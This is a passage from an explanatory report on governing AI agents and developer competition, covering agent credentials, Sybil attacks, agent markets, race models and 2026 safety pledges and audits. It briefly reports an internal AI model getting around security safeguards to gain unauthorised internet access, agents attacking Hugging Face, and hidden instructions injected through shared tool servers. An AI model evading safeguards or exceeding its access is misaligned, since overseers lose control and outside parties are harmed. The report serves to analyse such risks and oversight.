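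The standards are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. They compare this to the gap Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. The comparison understates the difficulty. Let's Encrypt only has to check that somebody controls a web address, which software can do in seconds, whereas tying an agent to a legally responsible owner may mean checking company records in dozens of countries.

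Withdrawing a credential is also hard. If a thief takes over an agent, the agent's owner has no reliable way to warn everyone who might check the credential. Decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. A thief can use a one-day credential for at most a day, but an agent that runs all year has to renew its credential every day.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents built by different companies exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. Such protocols don't prevent dishonesty, so one side of the server sale could lie about what was in the boxes even if both sides followed a protocol perfectly. Tomašev and colleagues call these protocols necessary but not sufficient, since large markets also need reliable authentication and billing.

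### One party posing as many

Reputation might give the buyer information that an identity can't, unless sellers can fake good reports. Suppose an honest seller has 40 reports from past customers, 36 of them good, for a score of 90%. A dishonest seller has cheated all five of its real customers. It registers 95 more agents, each of which reports a good deal, so 95 of its 100 reports are good, for a score of 95%. If an identity costs ten cents, the 95 agents cost the seller $9.50.

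In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The attack works against any system that counts identities, including voting and equal quotas. A dishonest seller can also use a new identity to escape a bad record. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but then honest newcomers can't get started.

As with quotas for computing capacity, the remedy is to count owners instead of agents. If the reputation system can detect that the 95 satisfied customers belong to the seller, it can ignore them, and the score falls to zero out of five. There can be far more agents than owners. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. Reid and colleagues take this as some evidence of fabricated identities, though a person can also run 88 agents openly.

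Counting owners requires a way to tell people apart. Tomašev and colleagues describe "proof of personhood" systems, which aim to give each human a single credential. BrightID relies on connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris. People could rent out their credentials, as some already write fake product reviews for pay, and neither system can easily stop them. If the dishonest seller has to pay $5 for each of 95 rented credentials, its attack costs $475. That would deter it from cheating on a $50 sale, but not on an $18,000 one.

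Reports from real customers can also mislead. When language models pass on and summarise what agents have heard about each other, praise tends to outweigh criticism. Reid and colleagues therefore want reputation systems to reward negative reports and resist Sybil attacks, and they knew of no deployed system that did both.

### Narrow permissions or shared standards

An organisation that still wants to run its agents on open networks can either restrict them to narrow tasks or give them broad freedom and rely on polycentric governance.

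A locked-down agent has few tools, a fixed procedure and tight limits on what it can do. Reid and colleagues give the example of a shop's assistant that helps customers choose from a catalogue, even if the customer is another agent. Locking an agent down needs no cooperation from anyone and limits the damage a dishonest counterparty can do, but it also makes the agent less useful. A purchasing agent that may buy only from 20 approved suppliers would never have found the cheaper servers.

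The value of those lost opportunities depends on the risk. If the stranger delivers, the company saves $2,000. If the stranger takes the money and disappears, the company loses $18,000 and still has to buy from its usual supplier. The stranger is worth trying only if the chance of fraud is below 10%, the point at which the expected saving equals the expected loss (0.9 × $2,000 = 0.1 × $18,000). If the company could recover half its loss, it could accept a risk of up to about 18%. Better compensation for fraud therefore makes more deals worthwhile even if sellers are no more honest.

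Under the polycentric option, an agent has to connect to infrastructure it trusts, find other agents that follow the same voluntary standards and verify that they do. No single body runs all of this. One organisation may issue identities while another keeps reputations and a third lists tools. The agent therefore depends on systems that its owner doesn't control and that somebody else can attack. For example, many agents may use the same tool server. If an attacker slips hidden instructions into the server's responses, the instructions can spread within hours to organisations that have no dealings with one another.

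Agents are also poor at judging strangers by their behaviour. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, where players try to find a hidden enemy among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted under either option. The two designs are opposites, but one company can use both. A general agent with no power to spend could search the open network for sellers, and a locked-down agent could handle the payment.

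### Markets with a controlled border

Tomašev and colleagues classify the markets that agents trade in by their origin and their separation from the human economy. A market can arise intentionally or by accident. Its border with the human economy can be permeable, so that money and shocks pass through freely, or impermeable. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes.

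The worry is that failures could spread from one agent to another. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. A similar crash among purchasing agents could empty bank accounts before anyone noticed.

One way to control the flow of money between agents and the wider economy is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose owners may together convert no more than 2% of this currency into dollars each day. In a panic, most of it would remain unconverted long enough for people to intervene. But an honest seller of servers may also wait weeks for its dollars, so it will prefer a buyer who pays in dollars directly. If enough sellers do the same, most trade will bypass the supervised exchange.

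Tomašev and colleagues call permeability the critical design variable, but acknowledge that it is a collective property that no single actor controls. They suggest that regulators might even ban deals with unregistered agents. A ban would work better than an appeal to sellers, but it requires the kind of authority that open networks lack.

One proposal for the market is to give every user the same amount of currency and let agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if nobody would prefer anyone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

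Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana values a block of computing time at 90 and a dataset at 20, while Ben values them at 50 and 60. Ana's agent buys the computing time for 60 and Ben's buys the dataset for 30. Counting unspent credits, Ana ends up with 90 + 40 = 130 and Ben with 60 + 70 = 130. Ana would have only 20 + 70 = 90 in Ben's place, and Ben would have only 50 + 40 = 90 in hers, so the result passes the test that neither prefers the other's outcome.

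If Ben's agent bids poorly and pays 80 for the dataset, he ends up with 60 + 20 = 80. He would now rather have Ana's result, which is worth 50 + 40 = 90 to him. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee a fair outcome if some people have better agents, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one.

The paper's most ambitious idea is the "mission economy", a market designed to reward progress towards a public goal such as limiting climate change. The paper also reports criticisms of earlier mission-based policies, including that governments tend to favour particular solutions and overlook harm to other goals. Agents might respond to such rewards more predictably than people do, but somebody would still have to choose the mission and measure progress towards it. The paper proposes designs but doesn't test any of these markets.

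### Rules written as blockchain contracts

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way for agents with different owners to make and enforce rules without a shared employer. The rules would be smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite.

AgentCity divides power among agents, software and people. Agents propose and vote on contracts that define tasks, budgets and deadlines, and software carries out the contracts. People judge disputes. The ledger links every agent to a human owner, so any penalty falls on that owner. People also write the basic rules, such as how the system calculates reputations, and agents can't change those rules.

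An agent that bids for a job gets a score:

score = 0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Fit measures how well the agent's skills match the job. An established agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a perfect fit that asks for 60% of the budget scores 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64. A newcomer with the same skills would tie only by asking for 15% of the budget.

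After each job, an agent's new reputation is λ times its old one plus (1 − λ) times its performance on that job. With λ = 0.9, a newcomer's reputation rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 after ten perfect jobs. If the agent cheats completely on the eleventh, its reputation drops only to about 0.74. The formula gives a $10 job the same weight as a $10,000 one, so an agent could build its reputation on small jobs and cheat on a large one.

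Deposits are meant to prevent this. Like a fine, a deposit has to be larger if the system catches fewer cheats. If it catches half of them and takes their whole deposit, a job on which an agent could steal $5,000 needs a deposit of more than $10,000. A deposit that large also keeps out honest owners who can't afford it.

Deposits are also the main barrier to Sybil attacks, but each agent has one vote, so an owner who can pay for a hundred deposits can have a hundred votes. AgentCity looks for groups of agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, though Ruan and Zhang concede that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape notice. The ledger already links agents to owners, so giving each owner one vote would be a simpler fix.

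A ledger also can't verify what happens outside it. It can show which agent agreed to deliver the servers and when the payment was sent, but someone has to check what was delivered. Ruan and Zhang likewise say that the public record shows how services connect, not whether each one works correctly inside.

The paper reports no results and presents all its claims as hypotheses. When it was published, only pilot studies with five agents and imitation contracts were finished. Experiments with 200 agents were still under way, and others with up to 1,000 were planned. The planned experiments will only simulate the different owners and the human judges.

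The central hypothesis is that if every agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will act as people intend. In the example of the ten companies with extra agents, every agent served its owner faithfully and the group still lost 70, which contradicts the simplest version of this hypothesis. If AgentCity works, it will probably be because its rules make owners pay for harm to others, so the experiments need to separate the effect of those payments from the effect of linking agents to owners.

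### Bargaining over side effects

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle an externality themselves if bargaining is cheap and easy. Krier proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining cheap and easy. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

One of his examples is a diesel truck that could take a shortcut down a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent announces a price for driving past, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

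Suppose the shortcut is worth $8 to the truck's owner and the fumes do $6 of harm to residents. If residents have a right to clean air, the owner can pay them $7 and both sides gain $1. If truck owners have a right to use the street, residents would have to pay at least $8 to keep the truck out, which is more than the harm, so it drives through for free. The truck takes the shortcut in both cases, and the starting right affects only whether the owner pays. If the harm were $10, the truck would stay away in both cases.

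This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Krier expects agents to cut the cost of a deal from perhaps $10,000 in legal fees to pennies, but even pennies can exceed the gain from a small deal. If the truck passes 500 homes and each negotiation costs half a cent, the total is $2.50, more than the $2 gained from the shortcut. Residents could save most of this by sharing one agent, and Krier suggests similar groups for neighbourhoods and cities.

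Letting people make claims with little effort has a drawback. A reader commenting on the essay points out that some effort is useful because it shows how much a person cares, and that AI has already made it very easy to send huge numbers of tailored job applications. If complaining about fumes takes no effort and might bring in money, many people without asthma will complain.

Unequal wealth is a harder problem. A family that urgently needs money might accept $2 for fumes that a rich family wouldn't tolerate for $20, so trucks would end up on the poorer street even if the harm were the same. If trucks had the right to drive there, the poorer family would have to pay to keep them out and might have only $1 to spend. Krier accepts that the starting rights therefore affect what happens as well as who pays. He would begin with the rights in existing law, change them through democratic politics,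 and settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of money.

He would also have governments or charities provide basic agents for people who can't afford one. He expects the gap to close as the technology gets cheaper, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Phones are a poor comparison because one person's newer phone doesn't make another's work worse, while a better agent on one side of a negotiation can take money from the other. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

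### Why free bargaining still fails

Even if bargaining were free and everyone equally rich, some good deals would fail. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for two sides that each know only their own value and can't be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- It is efficient, so every worthwhile deal goes ahead and no others do.
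- It is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- It is self-financing, so nobody outside the deal has to add money.

Suppose the shortcut's value to the truck's owner and the harm it causes could each be anything from $0 to $12, with every amount equally likely. The truck's agent makes a bid while the street's agent names a price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, they settle on the amount halfway between the two.

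The truck's agent has a reason to understate its value, and the street's agent has a reason to overstate the harm. In one equilibrium, the truck's agent bids two-thirds of its value plus $1, and the street's agent asks for two-thirds of the harm plus $3. With a value of $8 and a harm of $6, the bid is $6.33 and the asking price is $7, so the two sides miss a deal that would have gained them $2 in total. They make a deal only if the value exceeds the harm by at least $3, which happens in 28% of encounters, although a deal would be worthwhile in 50%. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, self-financing procedure does better on average in this example.

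The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, described earlier for computing capacity, would remove the reason to lie, but here it needs outside money. The truck's owner would pay $6, equal to the harm, and the residents would receive $8, equal to the value of the shortcut, so somebody else would have to supply the $2 difference each time.

Faster agents don't help, because the theorem already assumes that communication takes no time or effort. An agent that could prove how much its owner values a deal would remove the obstacle, but few owners would want it to reveal the worst price they would accept. Krier himself wants to keep people's preferences private. Competition does help. When a truck has five possible routes, whoever bargains for each street has less room to overstate the price, because the truck can take another route.

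A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner around a site cannot turn to another seller if one of them asks too much. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software combine their figures into one offer with a common price. He argues that owners would then have no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the project is worth $120,000 to the developer and three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. These amounts total $90,000, so the project should go ahead. But a common price has to be at least $60,000 to satisfy the third owner, which brings the total to $180,000, more than the project is worth. The third owner's figure also sets the price, so that owner can gain by exaggerating. Paying each owner a different amount would lower the total but give all three a reason to exaggerate.

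Krier's other safeguards are stronger. An owner who names a very high price would pay a regular fee based on it. At 1% a year, claiming that a house is worth $10 million to block a project would cost $100,000 annually. Owners who veto a project would also have to compensate the people who lose out because of the veto. Both measures discourage bluffing, but they give up the voluntary condition, because an owner can no longer refuse a project without paying. That may well be a good trade, but it requires someone with the power to collect the money.

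Krier accepts that role for the state. In his scheme, courts enforce the agents' contracts, and the law forbids harms that nobody should be able to buy, such as releasing a pathogen. His agents could replace many detailed regulations, but they would still need a common authority.

### What is in use and what is on paper

Parts of the server sale are already possible, mostly those that involve moving messages and money. The table shows the status as of August 2026, when Reid and colleagues published their report. For the three proposals, it shows the status described in the papers themselves.

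| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents that act on the open web | In use, for example through the open-source framework OpenClaw |
| Protocols for messages and tools | In use |
| Card payments by agents | In commercial use |
| Identifiers and credentials | Mature standards, but no widely trusted issuer for agents |
| Shared registries with reputation scores | In development, for example at MIT's Project NANDA |
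| Reputation that resists Sybil attacks | Not deployed |
| A way to halt failures that spread across platforms | Not built, and no standards body has brought the operators together |
| Agent markets with a controlled border | Design ideas |
| AgentCity | Design and small pilot studies |
| Agents that bargain over externalities | An essay |

Agents have begun to build some of the missing infrastructure themselves. In AI Village, a project where agents have shared an environment for more than a year, they set up a public contact page for outside agents, with machine-readable files. They revised the page's conventions when other agents had trouble using them, and listed themselves in several agent registries.

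Reid and colleagues warn that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now and may be impossible to add once huge numbers of agents are running. The first claim is likely true, but their favourite example, Let's Encrypt, counts against the second. It began issuing certificates in 2015, when the web was more than 20 years old, and still reached most of the web.

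## Competing developers and voluntary restraint

AI developers are in much the same position as agents on an open network, because nobody can tell all of them how fast to work. A developer that moves faster may win customers and investors, but if it tests or releases a model too soon, others bear part of the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI was testing them.

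Developers could slow down together, and in 2026 many of their leaders called for this. Whether they can keep an agreement to do so depends largely on what each would gain by breaking it.

### A race in which cutting corners helps

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reduced the problem to a four-step game between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI.

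1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60%, regardless of the losing team's precautions.

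A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams are fully safe, and one considers lowering its safety level by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/2 = 0.005, however many teams there are. It would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With two teams, it would have won half the time, so the added risk is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. This equals the gain in its chance of winning, so both teams stay safe.

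With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss from cutting safety falls to 0.002 while the gain is still 0.005. Every team therefore cuts its safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The teams stop at a safety level of 0.4, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. At this Nash equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 60%.

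All five teams would prefer that everyone had stayed safe, because each now has a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance of building a working AI, compared with 20% if they all had. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one remedy, a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits, which would make winning less tempting.

### Enmity and information

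When nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level for *n* teams is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity *e* between the five teams to 0.5 doubles their safety level to 0.8, because teams take less risk to win when they mind losing less.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Suppose the strongest team leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.2, and would prefer the resulting chance of success, nearly 20%, to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where its rival would have to abandon all precautions to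 overtake it.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams can lower the risk. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak. Public information can also be safer than private information. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.1, the risk is 70% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if all capabilities are public.

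Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers merge, build trust or agree on common aims. They did not test the model against real behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, taking risks to catch up like the weak teams in the model. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. However, playing an experimental game is very different from making decisions on a company's board.

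### What the model leaves out

One criticism is that a disaster also hurts the developer that causes it. The model already includes this, since the winner gets nothing after a disaster, but when enmity is 1, losing the race is as bad for a developer as a disaster. A company that comes second may keep most of its customers, so an enmity of 1 is probably too high for companies.

Disasters can also be smaller and mainly harm whoever caused them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who either pay for precautions and move more slowly, or skip them and risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. A developer has a stronger reason to be careful if it bears the whole loss. But the model leaves out harm to others, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that an accident at one company can hurt another.

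A second criticism is that safety can attract customers if they can find out which developers are careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but the public may discover that a developer was careless and refuse to use its products. Suppose a careless developer works twice as fast as a careful rival. It gets two-thirds of the market if nobody finds out, but would get half if it were careful too. If we ignore the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, the developer gains from carelessness only if the chance of discovery is below one in four.

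Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about employees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which safe practices help a company recruit, so competitors copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because, in his view, even the best practices are still woefully inadequate.

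The third criticism is that the race may have no single winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers for whom arriving first is an advantage but not decisive. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Every developer also keeps a business of some value unless there is a catastrophe, which destroys all three.

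The developers in Gan's model still race, because one that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models, about a third of the total, and becomes less likely to win the prize. It accepts another month of delay only if that delay cuts the industry's cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up) by at least 0.0275. Under a rule that slows all three developers equally, it accepts the extra month for a cut of only 0.0025, because none of them falls behind. A month's delay under such a rule also cuts the hazard three times as much, since all three slow down.

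Gan assumes, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that a common rule would lengthen this period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the chance without the rule is assumed to be 25% instead, the rule lowers it to 3.8%.

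Under the common rule, developers would nearly stop making models more capable, putting only 0.06% of their computing power into it. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and some versions of the model don't work, such as those where the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The model is more useful for comparing one developer's restraint with a common rule than for predicting a catastrophe.

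### The promises of 2026

Developers tried several kinds of restraint in 2026, and most of them left the important decisions with the company that made the promise.

| Restraint | What it promises | Who checks | What a breach costs | Rivals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, until February | To stop development if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic | Reputation | None |
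| OpenAI's pause in September | To stop training and evaluating most of its capable models for a time | OpenAI | Reputation | None |
| Anthropic's delay, announced in November | To start training its next model at least six weeks late | Anthropic | Reputation, and legal risk if it misled investors | None |
| Embedded evaluators | To give outsiders access similar to an employee's | The evaluators | Bad publicity if they report it | Those that make the same promise |
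| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing from the companies | Nobody | Nothing | None, unless the government acts |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board | Each company's own team, auditor and board | No set penalty | Six US companies |

### Companies that slowed down alone

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic held all four of Fama and Jensen's decision rights over its pledge, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

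The change makes sense in a race because, if a company pauses while a less careful rival catches up, the rival may win with a lower level of safety. But under the new condition, the company also keeps going when the race is close, which is when risk is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later in the year. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause set it back against competitors.

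Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

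Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, besides the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make later ones more capable.

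Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched developers arrived six weeks late, its chance of winning the main prize would fall from 33% to about 31%. That is a small loss if the extra time prevents a serious accident. The estimate is rough, and Gan chose the value of a lead to fit an assumed speed of racing rather than measuring it.

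The effect of such a delay is harder to estimate. In Gan's model, when one developer nearly stops its capability research, the other two only reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. A six-week delay is a much smaller step than nearly stopping research. It may still prevent a particular theft or accident at Anthropic, an effect the model doesn't include.

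Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month". Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

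That legal risk is the closest thing to a penalty here. It gives Anthropic a reason to describe the delay truthfully, but not to extend it. The newsletter also notes that new products kept arriving on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Promises that depend on rivals

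A company can also offer to slow down if its rivals do. This keeps it from falling behind, but the company doesn't have to slow down if even one rival refuses. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every competitor did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is too harsh if the aim is to find out whether rivals would agree, since somebody has to make the first offer. But a conditional pledge needs a date, a definition of slowing down and a way to tell when the condition is met.

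Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, as he recounts in the sequel. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did. The other two steps required cooperation from others. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and then the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

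OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match the commitment to evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. By 15 September there were reports that developers had privately discussed setting up a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

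The promise to admit evaluators went further than the endorsements because a company could act on it immediately. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Admitting evaluators is also easier for other companies to match than a pause, since they can do it without falling behind their competitors.

An evaluator inside a company could see whether a training run has started or whether staff are ignoring a safety rule. But the September commitment covers access and doesn't limit how fast the company may develop AI. If an evaluator objects and the company continues, the evaluator's main power is to tell others, if the terms of access allow it.

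### The letter and the accord

In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

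The letter shows that senior people at rival companies share a worry and know that the others share it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it might reduce enmity a little. But its signatories ask the government to act without committing themselves or their companies to slow down in the meantime.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September does commit companies. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

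- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to put the steps into law later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

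In Fama and Jensen's terms, the accord separates monitoring the models from building them, which improves on a company checking itself. But there is no common auditor or agreed way to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend the client. Two companies could both pass their audits while meeting quite different standards.

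Two months later, on 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. It is therefore too early to judge whether the audits work.

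Even perfect audits would not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling developers to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Gan tests what more safety work could achieve if developers still chose their own pace. When each developer devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%.

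### Why a shared pause needs inspectors

Suppose the three evenly matched developers in Gan's model agree to pause for two months. If all three do, each still has a 33% chance of the main prize. If one secretly carries on, it gains a two-month lead and its chance rises to about 37%. If inspectors discover this after a week and the others resume at once, its lead is only a week and its chance rises to 33.7%, so quick detection makes cheating much less attractive even without a fine.

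Some people doubt that developers would want to cheat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual argument for racing, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases risks for the racer too, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

Verification would matter even if that is right. Suppose two developers value the outcomes as follows.

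| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 8 | 4 |

Neither developer wants to cheat, since a shared pause is worth 10 to each and racing while the other pauses is worth only 8. But a developer that pauses alone gets nothing, and if both race, each gets 4. If a developer believes its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each developer is only 60% sure that the other will pause, both will race. An inspector can raise their confidence in each other without changing what either wants.

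An inspector would have to see what a company uses its chips for as well as how many it has, because training, safety research and serving customers all use the same chips. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even harder to check. During the wait, the company may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make later models more capable. Better tools for finding errors in code could serve both purposes, and Anthropic decides whether a project is allowed.

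An inspector also learns things that rivals would like to know. A developer may refuse access for fear of leaks, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. An inspector could limit both problems by telling the other companies only whether each developer is keeping the pause, not how capable its AI systems are.

### What competition law allows

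Companies that could verify each other's compliance might still have to defend their agreement in court. Competition law generally lets a company slow its own work, but it restricts agreements between rivals. If three developers jointly delayed their next models by 90 days, customers would wait longer for better products, and each company could keep selling its old models without fear that the other two would outdo them.

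Whether a US court would forbid this depends partly on what kind of agreement it is. Courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it had some benefit. Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and work on common standards, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan argues for treating safety standards and agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. He also notes that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though its commitments don't limit speed.

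A shared pause is awkward to defend because it is meant to protect slower companies from faster ones, which is also what a cartel does. OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. This makes sense as a way to stop a race, but the companies would have to show that the pause was no longer or broader than safety required. An independent inspector's report would help them more than their own account would.

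Public promises to match one another fall somewhere between separate decisions and an agreement. A company's announcement that it has admitted evaluators seems fairly safe, since admitting them doesn't reduce what customers can buy. A promise such as "We will delay our next model if you delay yours" looks more like an invitation to collude. If a government set a waiting period, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

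### Reasons to reject a slowdown

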